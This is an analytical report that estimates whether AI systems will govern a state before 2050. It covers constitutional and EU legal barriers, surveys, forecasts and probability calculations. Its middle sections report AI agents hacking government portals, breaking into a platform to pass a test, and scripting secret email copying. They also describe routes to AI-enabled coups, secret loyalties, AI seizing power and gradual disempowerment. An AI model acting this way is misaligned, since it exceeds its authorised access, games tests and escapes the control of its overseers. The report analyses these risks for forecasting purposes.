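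German law is stricter about who may receive the power to issue regulations. Under Article 80 of the Basic Law, parliament can give this power only to the federal government, a minister or the state governments, and must define its content, purpose and extent. A minister could still sign whatever regulations an AI system drafted.

### Human judges and human oversight

The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 states, gives people the right to an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". It doesn't specify a human judge, because its drafters in 1950 had no reason to, but judges would probably read it as requiring one. A state could avoid this requirement only by persuading the court in Strasbourg that the treaty allows AI judges, changing the treaty or leaving it.

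A state could keep human judges and still count as governed mainly by AI, since the test of final authority allows judges to review AI decisions for legality. Because decisions are weighted, judges could also continue to decide on detention if AI controlled most public money and made most of the rules that bind people.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. A member state can authorise such decisions by law if the law includes suitable safeguards. Having an official nominally approve an automated decision may not be enough to avoid Article 22, because in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score produced by a company was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily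 on it.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that decide on public benefits, assess asylum claims or help judges. Someone must be able to understand the system's output, disregard it and stop the system. In July 2026, an amending law postponed these requirements until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

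The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. A benefits system might comply if an official could stop it but never looked at a claim, even though its decisions would still count as the AI's under the UK regulator's test. The Act's list of high-risk uses also doesn't include making laws or budgets.

### American laws against AI personhood

Several American states have denied AI legal personhood, the status that lets an entity hold legal rights and duties. These laws are directly relevant because a US state has its own legislature and constitutionally protected powers, so it fits the definition of an autonomous region.

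*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) identifies Idaho's 2022 law and Utah's 2024 law as the first to forbid officials to recognise AI as a person. Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) applies the ban to every "governmental entity" and lists AI with land, plants and the weather. Counsel Stack's *Utah Statutes* (2026) defines that term to include the courts and the legislature. A later legislature could still repeal the ban by ordinary statute.

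The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that have passed or considered laws on AI personhood or consciousness, but some of these efforts have had limited results. North Dakota dropped its proposed ban and, as Liebman notes, passed only a general definition of "person". The Regulatory Review lists Tennessee's bill as pending, but the state had already excluded AI from its definition of "person". Orrick, a law firm, dates the Tennessee law to 23 April 2026, and the bill tracker FastDemocracy shows that the state House passed it by 93 votes to 2. Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 to 2, but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no progress after 21 April. In HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026), the bill's sponsor said he would look for ways to revive some of his ideas.

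The sponsors were also concerned about uses of AI outside government. Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions candidates in Wyoming and abroad who tried to run AI systems for office, AI systems as company bosses, and users who became attached to chatbots. In Ohio, the prohibitions summarised in Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025) concern marriage, business leadership, property and liability.

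A government may be able to obey an AI without making it a legal person. Australian statutes already treat a computer's decision as that of a department head, and Utah could pass a similar law without giving the computer any rights. Whether Utah's ban on AI personhood would stop a larger transfer of power depends on what personhood means. On the orthodox theory that Liebman describes, anything with legal rights or duties is a person, which is why companies and ships can be persons. On the rival "bundle" theory, personhood arises from a collection of particular rights and duties. A court that accepted this theory might decide that an AI with enough official powers was effectively a person.

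The Regulatory Review criticises these laws because none of them expires or requires a scientific review. The lopsided votes are better evidence about legislators' motives than about the law. Legislators of both parties could keep AI out of the legal community while losing almost no political support.

| Barrier | What would remove it | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's rule that state authority comes from the people | A new constitution | Human final authority |
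| Age and citizenship rules for US elected office | A constitutional amendment | Human final authority |
| Right to an independent tribunal in Europe | A new reading of the treaty, a new text or withdrawal | Probably human judges |
| Oversight duty in the EU AI Act | EU legislation | Power to intervene in listed uses |
| Article 22 of the GDPR | A national statute with safeguards | Human involvement in individual cases |
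| Bans on AI personhood in Idaho and Utah | An ordinary state statute | Legal status, but not necessarily public decisions |
| The UAE minister's rule on decisions about livelihoods | A new instruction or decree | Human involvement in serious individual cases |

### Why rulers would keep the last word

Politicians benefit from the powers they would give up to an AI. A minister who controls spending can reward supporters, and a prime minister who controls appointments can discourage rivals from rebelling. Voters who dislike an AI's tax rise can't vote the AI out, so they might still blame elected politicians. A party could campaign to hand over power, but its candidates would be running for seats that left them little to decide.

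Losing power is more dangerous for an autocrat, who may face exile, prison or death, than for a prime minister, who usually retires. An AI with final authority could dismiss an autocrat, and anyone who gained control of its instructions could use it against him.

Governments also have reasons to give AI more power, most obviously speed. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that governments would by default assign most tasks to AI that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of intellectual tasks, because it would be cheaper, better and easier to scale than officials. Much of this conclusion follows from how the paper defines such AI. As an example of how slowly agencies adapt, the paper describes a tax department that had no clear process for acting on a fraud-detection model's findings, even though the model had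 correctly identified fake firms.

A government under pressure to move faster has more reason to give up human review of AI decisions than to give up its veto over them. In the invented state with 9 million automated decisions a year, ten minutes of human review for each would take 1.5 million hours, or the full working time of about 940 officials. A cabinet that could cancel any decision, and did so ten times a year, would need almost no staff for it. The government can therefore drop the review and keep the veto, which would raise AI's share of decisions by count and weight without giving it final authority.

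Competition between states has much the same effect. If one country approves a factory in a day and its neighbour takes a year, the neighbour has a reason to automate permits, but not to give AI control of its budget. War is a partial exception, because a commander's veto is of little use if an attack is over before anyone can exercise it.

Distrust of corrupt officials gives leaders a reason to put AI over their subordinates, as Rama promised to do in procurement. Bullock and colleagues expect AI systems to reduce the problem of officials pursuing their own aims instead of following instructions. Leaders who want this benefit will want an AI that follows instructions, including their own.

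The wish to depend on fewer people is probably strongest in autocracies. As an invented example, suppose a ruler has a 3% chance each year of losing power to disloyal officials or officers. Replacing most of them with AI cuts this to 1% but adds a risk from the engineers and suppliers who control the AI. If that risk is 1% a year, the chance of staying in power for ten years rises from 74% to 82%. If it is 2.5%, the chance falls to 70%. The choice therefore depends on whether the ruler can trust the few people who remain.

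The only common motive for transferring power irrevocably is the wish for credibility, which led governments to give up control of interest rates. A government with a terrible reputation might bind itself to an AI's decisions for the same reason, but it would have to persuade people that nobody was secretly controlling the system.

### What the public wants

Elected governments would also need voters' support, and few people choose to have AI decide for them when they have other options. The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that studies public participation in AI, asked people how they would most like their community to make decisions. It found that 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them, while 49.7% wanted an AI to explain the issues so that they could decide.

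| Date | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By August 2026 | 1,103 people in 69 countries | How would they most like to handle community decisions? | 3.7% chose an AI deciding for them |
| By August 2026 | The same survey | If AI decided more accurately than people, should it ever set the rules everyone lives under? | 65.8% said never |
| July–August 2026 | 5,154 US adults | Should AI make the final call, unsupervised, on hiring, loans, college places, parole or medical priority? | Fewer than 10% said yes |
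| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 US adult citizens | How much do they trust AI to make ethical decisions? | 23% a great deal or a fair amount, 64% not much or not at all |
| 31 October–2 November 2025 | 1,496 likely US voters aged 18–39 | If AI keeps improving, should an advanced system replace most lawmakers' control over policy? | 41% in favour, 49% against |
| 2021 | 2,769 people in 11 countries | Should an AI take some seats in parliament? | 75% in favour in China, 60% against in the US, 69% against in the UK |
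| January 2019 | 2,500 adults in seven European countries | Would they prefer AI to politicians for policy decisions? | About 25% in favour |

The first American result comes from Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, which included no question about politicians, and the second comes from YouGov (2026). The 41% figure is from Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025). IE University in Spain ran the two oldest surveys, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) and Proto Thema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021).

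The results differ partly because the surveys sampled different groups. The Collective Intelligence Project recruited people online, 67% of them under 35, and doesn't claim that they represent any country. Rasmussen surveyed only voters under 40, and the survey's sponsor, the free-market Heartland Institute, used the result to warn about young people's attitudes.

Wording probably explains more. According to The Washington Times (2025), Rasmussen asked people to imagine that AI continued to improve and then to accept or reject one proposal. The Collective Intelligence Project offered several arrangements, so someone who would tolerate government by AI could choose an arrangement they liked better.

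People also distinguish between how well AI decides and whether it should decide. In the same survey, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives, ten times the share who wanted it to decide. At least 45% of every demographic group accepted the explanation that people should decide because they are the ones affected, an objection that would still apply if AI improved.

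Support doesn't seem to be growing quickly either. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* gave almost the same figure for 2025, 37%, although the project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* had found small increases between rounds that year. The project's *Democracy and AI* puts the figure at 58%, but that is probably a mistake, since *How the World Lives with AI* gives 58% as the share who trust chatbots more than elected representatives.

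Rasmussen's respondents will be between 42 and 63 in 2049, when they will hold many of the senior posts in American politics. If they kept their views and younger voters shared them, a large minority would support AI government. But people often support hypothetical proposals more than real ones, and the campaigns that ran AI candidates won between 0.3% and 9% of the vote.

### Possible first adopters

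Large democracies have the most administrative work to automate, but also the strongest barriers to giving AI final authority. Courts, opposition parties, regional governments and civil servants could each delay the transfer. Swiss voters could bypass reluctant politicians, because 100,000 signatures can force a vote on a constitutional amendment. The amendment would still need a majority of both voters and cantons, and in most surveys well under half of respondents support AI decision-makers.

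Small autocracies can adopt AI much faster because a ruler can order every ministry to use it, as the UAE's leaders have done, without having to win an election on it. The Jakarta Post (2026) argues that government by AI would base its legitimacy on results, while democracies base theirs on how people choose their rulers. An autocrat who already claims to deserve power because the economy grows would therefore find government by AI easier to justify. This makes a small, rich autocracy the most likely place for a deliberate attempt to have AI make most government decisions by number. AI is unlikely to gain final authority there, because the ruler would probably keep the power to cancel the programme.

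A very small democracy might be a better candidate for a binding transfer of power to AI. If two-thirds of a 15-member parliament could amend the constitution, the transfer would need only ten votes. Such a state may also struggle to staff its ministries and courts. But it would probably depend on a foreign company for the AI. It would probably also depend on donors or lenders, who could object as they did when El Salvador and the Central African Republic adopted bitcoin. Bankruptcy could make a government more willing to accept outside control, as it did in Newfoundland, though creditors would have to prefer an AI to their own officials.

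Autonomous regions add many possible first adopters, but national governments and courts limit what the regions can do. The US Constitution guarantees each state a "republican form of government", and Congress could refuse to accept an AI government as republican. An EU region would remain subject to the GDPR and the AI Act. A region could still automate most of its own decisions, particularly if it controls taxes, licences and welfare.

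Special economic zones are attractive for experiments because investors can write many of the rules before residents arrive, but they are easy to abolish. Honduras let private investors run zones with their own regulations, including Próspera on the island of Roatán. Its Congress repealed the law behind them in 2022, and its Supreme Court ruled them unconstitutional in 2024. Many zones wouldn't count anyway, because they have only tax and customs privileges and no legislature or executive with protected powers.

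### Seizing power with AI

Legal barriers offer little protection against someone willing to break the law. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. If AI systems ran weapons, surveillance and ministries in place of people, they might not refuse such orders.

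*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to the leader personally. A developer could build a secret loyalty into systems that a government later installs. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

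Bullock and colleagues mention AI-assisted coups only in passing, as an example of how AI could coordinate people who don't know what they are taking part in. They focus more on the centralisation of control. They expect that a very small number of people will end up making the decisions if governments introduce highly capable AI without building in ways for many people to influence it. They call this danger a "despotic Leviathan", a state too strong for its citizens to restrain.

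A human dictator of such a state would keep final authority, but the answer could still be yes by count or by weight, because a dictator with few human officials would have to leave almost everything to machines. AI would gain final authority only if the systems stopped obeying him. Bullock and colleagues consider that possible too, if systems developed their own goals and manipulated the government to keep and extend their influence. The political motives that make a voluntary transfer unlikely would not prevent this.

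They also describe the opposite failure, an "absent Leviathan", in which companies and private groups gain AI faster than governments do and the state can no longer govern them. The answer to this report's question would then still be no, even if AI systems outside the state had more power over people's lives than its officials did.

### Losing influence without a formal act

People could also lose control of a state without a coup or a vote. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that even incremental improvements in AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any AI system being hostile.

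Their argument is that governments depend on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, which gives citizens some power even between elections because they can strike, refuse orders or leave. As AI does more of this work, governments need citizens less and have weaker reasons to serve them. Each ministry or company that replaces people gains an advantage over those that don't, so people may go along with a process that few of them would have chosen. The effects also reinforce one another, since companies that rely on AI could lobby for laws that suit them, and a state that taxes those companies would have a reason to agree.

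Oil states are a rough test of the first step. The Gulf monarchies can pay for government from oil and gas, and their rulers have conceded little power to citizens. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, but it already had strong institutions. This suggests that losing leverage as taxpayers endangers citizens mainly where they have no other secure way to influence the government.

A parliament could lose influence because it had too much to read. If it passes 100 laws a year of 50 pages each, a member who reads 30 pages an hour needs 167 hours to read them all. If AI drafting increases the number of laws tenfold, reading them takes 1,667 hours, slightly more than a working year. Members would have to rely on AI summaries, and AI's share by weight would grow even though parliament kept final authority.

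*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the account by Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. People who are losing jobs and influence would still have votes for much of that time, so they could elect governments that tax AI, restrict it or reserve certain work for humans. Kulveit and colleagues, who call for international coordination, could answer that a country that did this would fall behind its rivals. Their argument is therefore weakest where states can agree on limits, or where voters accept some economic loss to keep control.

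AI could also give citizens more control over government. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 77.2% said they would be more likely to take part in a community decision if AI gave them a personal report on what it would mean for their household. Bullock and colleagues imagine a "digital twin", an AI model of a citizen's preferences that could vote on the citizen's behalf if it was right 99% of the time. The citizen would keep final control only by checking some of those votes. At that accuracy, a twin that cast 500 votes a year would get about five wrong, and a citizen who never checked wouldn't know which ones.

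## Combining the evidence into an estimate

For the answer to be yes, three things must happen before 2050. AI must become capable and trusted enough to govern, a government with the legal power to hand over its decisions must try doing so, and AI must then make most of those decisions for a year. Forecasters have worked hard on estimating when AI will be capable enough. We have to estimate the rest from evidence about laws, rulers and past projects, and any probability we get that way is partly a guess.

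### When AI could do the work

Forecasts of general AI differ by about 20 years. On 26 October 2026, the median date that about 1,900 Metaculus forecasters gave for the first general AI system was November 2030, with quartiles of March 2028 and October 2036. The median for a weaker kind of general AI was September 2027.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much later date. In April and May 2026, its median expert gave an 80% chance that most members of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert put the chance that they will agree by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50% and by 2065 at 75%. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, with a median date of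 2047 if it happens.

Under the institute's definition, AGI must be commercially available and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A system that could run a tax office and draft a budget would not qualify if it wrote mediocre film scripts. A government could therefore have AI good enough for its purposes years before the panel agreed that AGI existed.

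The question is also about what panellists will agree on, which may lag behind what AI can do. A commenter on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post about the same panel, partly defends questions about other people's opinions because they can encourage honest answers.

The experts may be too cautious as well. The institute asked them to forecast the length of software tasks, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

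AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which collects figures from Metaculus and Manifold, was last updated in June 2026 and put the chance of AGI at 49% before 2030, 68% before 2035 and 84% before 2046. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five kinds of experts and found that every group had shortened its estimates but none was especially reliable. A figure of 80% for AI that could run a state in time is defensible, though it gives more weight to the forecasting platforms than to the experts.

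### Agents that exceeded their instructions

A capable system can still be unfit to hold public power, and AI agents gave governments several reasons to worry about this in 2026. In an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to find figures on Australia's spending on medicines. Stone (2026) reports in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* that the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and gained write access to its server. The agent got in on 18 June, and OpenAI says it didn't discover the break-in until 11 August, 54 days later. The Australian government found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

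OpenAI's agents also accessed data from the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack an Education Department website (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*). In July, agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to help them pass. OpenAI called this an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test (Hindustan Times, *'Significant loss of control'*). On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them.

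None of these agents held public office, but the same behaviour would be a serious fault in an agent that did. Officials have only the powers the law gives them. A tax agent told to establish someone's income might break into a bank's records, and the resulting assessment could be accurate but unlawful. Slow discovery would make the damage worse. In the invented state, where AI settles 9 million cases a year, a fault that went unnoticed for 54 days could affect 1.3 million decisions.

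When an agency uses an AI agent for routine work, it can limit the agent to the records and tools it needs, and can correct individual decisions later. Giving AI final authority is harder to make safe. Hindustan Times reports that a United Nations scientific panel describes loss of control as a situation in which humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. A government that gave AI final authority would deliberately stop directing it and would rely on being able to shut it down in an emergency. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that OpenAI lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure during the July attack. If a leading developer can lose that control, a small state has reason to doubt that it could shut down its AI when it needed to.

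The incidents can't be turned into a failure rate without knowing how many tasks agents completed within their instructions. The incidents may also prompt better safeguards. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) calls such cases "warning shots" and argues that early ones are useful because weaker systems are easier to correct. But developers may fix the behaviour they can see and leave its cause in place. For example, training that penalises lies may teach a system to avoid only the lies people would detect.

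Even capable, well-behaved AI would govern only if someone let it or it took power. Metaculus forecasters expect general AI within a few years, but a smaller group of them put an AI president of the United States centuries away. If governing means holding final authority, AI must be capable for a transfer of power to be sensible, but that capability gives rulers no reason to give up their own power. If governing is measured by the number of decisions made, Swedish agencies show that most can be automated without AI.

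### Multiplying three probabilities

A simple estimate multiplies the chance that AI is capable and trusted enough to govern, the chance that some government then tries it, and the chance that the attempt succeeds and lasts. Each probability assumes the earlier conditions hold. The values below are illustrative.

| Reading | Capable and trusted enough | A government tries | Majority reached and kept for a year before 2050 | Result |
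|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final authority | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 3.6% |
| Weight | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 14.4% |
| Count | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 53.2% |

For final authority, the 0.15 is a judgment about whether any ruler would hand power to AI. The Newfoundland precedent gave about a 2% chance of this, assuming one transfer in ten went to an AI system. A higher figure is reasonable once capable AI exists, because autonomous regions and tiny states add many candidates, and some of them struggle to staff a government. The 0.30 reflects how easily such a transfer could fail, since it would have to meet every part of the test for final authority and survive objections from lenders and neighbours.

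If governing is measured by the number of decisions, most of what is needed already exists. Current models can read a claim and apply a rule to it, and the UAE has set a 2028 target for moving federal work to AI agents. The last figure is 0.70 and not higher mainly because AI might not replace the rule-based software that already decides many cases.

A government could let AI make most of its decisions, weighted by importance, and still keep its veto. But it would have to automate judgments that nearly all governments still reserve for people.

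The next table changes one value at a time and keeps the other two fixed. The last row sets all three to their low values or all three to their high values.

| Value changed | Range for final authority | Result | Range for count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable and trusted enough | 0.40 to 0.95 | 1.8% to 4.3% | 0.80 to 0.99 | 45% to 55% |
| A government tries | 0.02 to 0.40 | 0.5% to 9.6% | 0.50 to 0.95 | 33% to 63% |
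| Majority reached and kept | 0.10 to 0.60 | 1.2% to 7.2% | 0.30 to 0.90 | 23% to 68% |
| All three | | 0.1% to 23% | | 12% to 85% |

If governing is defined as holding final authority, the estimate would rise only to 4.5% even if AI were certain to be capable enough. Two people who agree about when AGI will arrive can still give estimates that differ twentyfold if they disagree about whether rulers would give up that authority. If governing is instead measured by the number of decisions made, the factor with the widest range is whether AI makes a majority of them, which depends on how agencies choose to build their software.

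The date when AI becomes capable also matters because an earlier date leaves more time for somebody to try. Suppose that once AI is capable, there is a 1% chance each year that a government tries to give it final authority, and that the attempt must begin by January 2049. If capable AI arrives at the end of 2030, that leaves 18 years and a 16.5% chance of an attempt. If it arrives at the start of 2047, that leaves two years and a 2% chance. The 0.15 in the first table therefore fits Metaculus's dates much better than the institute's.

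### Why the product can be too low

Carlsmith used the same method to estimate the risk that AI permanently disempowers humanity by 2070. The five premises leading to that outcome, with the probability given to each, were:

- it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at tasks such as strategy or hacking (65%);
- there are strong incentives to build them (80%);
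- it is much harder to build ones that won't seek power than ones that will but still look attractive to use (40%);
- some of them seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%);
- this grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power (40%).

The product is 5.4%. In May 2022, about a year after first publishing the report, Carlsmith put the overall risk of such a catastrophe above 10%.

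Carlsmith lists several ways this kind of calculation can mislead. One is that people rarely give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the final estimate too much. If ten conditions each have a 98% chance, all ten hold 82% of the time. A forecaster who won't go above 90% for any of them gets at most 35%.

Forecasters also find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if the earlier premises came true. For example, suppose there is a one-in-five chance that people come to trust AI deeply. In that case, a government tries to give it final authority with probability 0.55 and succeeds with probability 0.70. Otherwise the figures are 0.05 and 0.20. On average, the chance of an attempt is 0.15 and the chance of success is 0.30, as in the table. But the chance of both is

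0.2 × 0.55 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.085

and not 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045. An attempt is itself a sign that people trust AI, so the chance of success after an attempt is 57%. With 0.8 for capability, the estimate rises from 3.6% to 6.8%. A forecaster who chose 0.30 without first imagining a world in which a government had actually tried would have nearly halved the answer.

Breaking a forecast into steps still has advantages, since some events do depend on many conditions. Carlsmith points out that forecasting the conclusion directly, or with very few premises, can hide how many things have to go right. A forecaster can check the estimate by repeating it with fewer steps and by considering the opposite outcome. For example, someone who gives AI government a 4% chance can ask whether a 96% chance of continued human government seems right.

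### Adding separate routes

A product also leaves out every path that skips one of its steps. An AI that seizes power doesn't need a government to try anything, and a parliament can drift into obeying AI without ever deciding to. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the chances of four routes, and the routes are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)

These illustrative values are for final authority. The decree and the very small territory together make up the 3.6% from the product above.

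| Route | What would happen | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Decree | A ruler or legislature gives AI the last word and can't easily take it back | 2.0% |
| Very small territory | A tiny state or autonomous region does so because it lacks staff or money | 1.6% |
| Gradual drift | Following AI becomes a binding convention, as in the account of gradual disempowerment | 1.0% |
| Seizure | AI systems take control of a state and stop obeying people | 2.0% |

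The result is 6.4%. The seizure figure is the most disputed. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's 10% by 2070 and places half of that risk before 2049 might put the seizure figure at 5%, which would raise the total to 9.3%. Some of the catastrophes in Carlsmith's estimate would not count, though, because a takeover that killed everyone would leave no state to govern.

The routes aren't independent, since both a decree and a seizure require very capable AI. If no two routes happened in the same future, the total would be the sum of their probabilities, 6.6%. If the others could occur only in futures where the most likely one also occurred, it would be 2%. Dependence can therefore lower the 6.4% estimate a lot but barely raise it. One event could also make some routes more likely and others less likely. A failed seizure in one country would probably discourage decrees everywhere else.

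Listing routes can also exaggerate a probability. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes this as the opposite of the error that long chains cause. A forecaster who thinks of ten routes and gives each 1%, because 1% seems small, gets a combined probability of 9.6%, even if most of them should be 0.01%. A route should get its own figure only if somebody can explain how it would happen and why the other routes don't already include it.

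By count, drift is probably the most important route. Each agency could replace its software for its own reasons until AI had a majority that no government had aimed for. If there were a 10% chance of this happening, independent of deliberate attempts, the 53% estimate would rise to 58%.

### How to choose what to watch

Because the inputs are so uncertain, it helps to know which events should change them. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues developed a method for finding such events and applied it to the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each participant gave a probability of extinction, then named events that would change it substantially and said by how much. A "tree" arranges these events by date and gives a new probability depending on whether each one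 happens.

The researchers turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters gave quick answers to all of them, and people who knew the experts' views ranked the questions. The answers and rankings helped the team choose a shorter list, and participants then spent about 20 minutes forecasting each question on it.

They then calculated how much each answer would tell a forecaster. In the standard measure of this kind, a change from probability *p* to probability *q* carries this much information:

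*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

The value of a question is the average of this over "yes" and "no", weighted by how likely each answer is. Dividing that value by the forecaster's total uncertainty gives the share of the uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove.

For AI government, the measure often rates modest events as more informative than dramatic ones. Suppose the starting probability is 4%. A dramatic event with a 1% chance would raise it to 40%, while a modest event with a 30% chance would raise it to 8%. Learning whether the dramatic event happens would remove 3.9% of the uncertainty on average, compared with 4.8% for the modest one. The modest event is more informative because it is more likely to happen and because its absence would lower the estimate to 2.3%.

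The method produced more informative questions than those already popular on Metaculus and Manifold. For questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average (*p* = 0.025). For questions that resolve later, they were 11 times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance.

Superforecasters and experts both ranked the question on administrative disempowerment, which Manifold also hosts, first among those for 2030. The high score among superforecasters was largely due to one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would multiply the risk of extinction by 100. On average, experts put the risk of extinction at 17% and said the event would nearly double it. Only five experts answered that question, and no difference between individual questions was statistically significant.

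These multipliers don't apply to AI government, because AI can govern a state without anyone dying, and extinction would leave no state to govern. The study's method is more useful here.

One of its questions may already be close to a "yes". It asks whether developers will try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $5 million after it has sought power, for example by hacking. Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* stood at 66% on 17 May 2025, with eight traders. The 2026 attacks seem to meet the hacking condition, so the answer may depend on whether stopping a group of agents counts as disabling the system.

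### Signs for and against

The signs below have dates by which someone could check them. The dates without a law or government plan behind them are suggestions.

| When to check | Sign | Direction | Strength and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| From March 2027 | Federal AI agents in the UAE refuse residency permits without an official considering the case | For, by count and weight | Moderate: breaks a minister's limit on decisions about livelihoods |
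| End of 2027 | Albania awards contracts without an official examining the ranking of bids | For, by weight | Weak: contracts are a minority of public money |
| From 2 December 2027 | EU regulators or courts require a person to assess each high-risk case | Against, by count | Moderate: affects 27 states, but not the Gulf |
| April 2028 | An outside audit finds that AI makes most decisions in the UAE | For, by count | Very strong: only the one-year requirement would remain |
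| April 2028 | The UAE meets its target by counting services that AI merely supports | Against, by count | Weak: more than 20 years would remain |
| End of 2028 | Australia lets computers make discretionary decisions on disability support, and the law survives in court | For, by count and weight | Moderate: opens work that governments have kept for people |
| 2030 | A new Swedish audit finds AI deciding more than 10% of cases | For, by count | Strong: the figure was zero in 2019 |
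| 2035 | A state gives AI control of one field, such as interest rates, that ordinary statutes can't reverse | For, by final authority | Strong: no ruler has yet accepted an AI decision-maker that can't be overruled |
| 2035 | Several governments have banned agents from deciding cases for five years | Against, by count | Strong: earlier scandals ended particular methods but not automation |
| 2035 | Fixed rules still make most automated decisions where automation is highest | Against, by count | Strong: agencies would have had a decade to switch |
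| 2040 | General AI has existed for years and no state has given it binding authority over even one field | Against, by final authority | Moderate: fewer than nine years would remain to start |

The first Emirati date is the launch of the assistant Mira. The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) describes the platform behind the federal agents as managing government processes with "little human intervention", while WAM says that human oversight will continue "where required". A published list of the decisions that require human oversight would be more useful than either description, and if the list shrank, that would be evidence of a move towards government mainly by AI.

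Several events that would make headlines deserve little weight. Another AI minister would show that a leader wanted attention, as Diella's appointment did. The arrival of general AI in 2030 would matter less than it might seem, because the estimate based on final authority already includes an 80% chance of capable AI. A country granting legal rights to nonhuman entities, which AI Digest lists as 54% likely by 2040, would also be weak evidence, because such rights need not include any power to govern. New Zealand made a river a legal person in 2017 without giving it a role in government.

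A fall in incidents involving rogue agents would be hard to interpret. It could mean developers had made AI safer, which would encourage governments to delegate more. But Carlsmith argues that more capable systems will be better at predicting whether people would notice an attempt to gain power, so incidents could become rarer while the underlying problem remained. Independent tests in which agents don't know anyone is watching would help separate the two explanations.

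### Updating the estimate

To use a sign, a forecaster has to estimate how much more likely it would be if AI government were coming than if it weren't. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that AI will have final authority over some state before 2050 at 4%, close to the 3.6% from the product. Suppose also that by 2035 a small state gives an AI system control of its interest rates in a way that ordinary statutes can't reverse. The forecaster thinks this had a 30% chance if AI government was coming and a 10% chance if it wasn't, making it three times as likely in the first case.

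The starting odds are 4 to 96. Multiplying by three gives 12 to 96, and

12 / (12 + 96) ≈ 11%

If a state put an AI in charge of interest rates, the estimated probability of AI government would nearly triple. It would still be unlikely, because most states that took this step would give AI no further powers.

The forecaster must also lower the estimate if the date passes without a transfer. Under the same assumptions, the chance of no transfer was 70% if AI government was coming and 90% if it wasn't. The odds become 4 × 0.7 to 96 × 0.9, and the probability falls from 4% to 3.1%. This change is much smaller because no transfer was the likely outcome either way.

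A second sign that was also three times as likely would raise the 11% to 27%, but only if it were independent of the first. If a neighbouring state copied the interest-rate law a month later, both laws might reflect the same consultant's advice or the same banking crisis. In that case, multiplying the odds by three again would count much of the same evidence twice.
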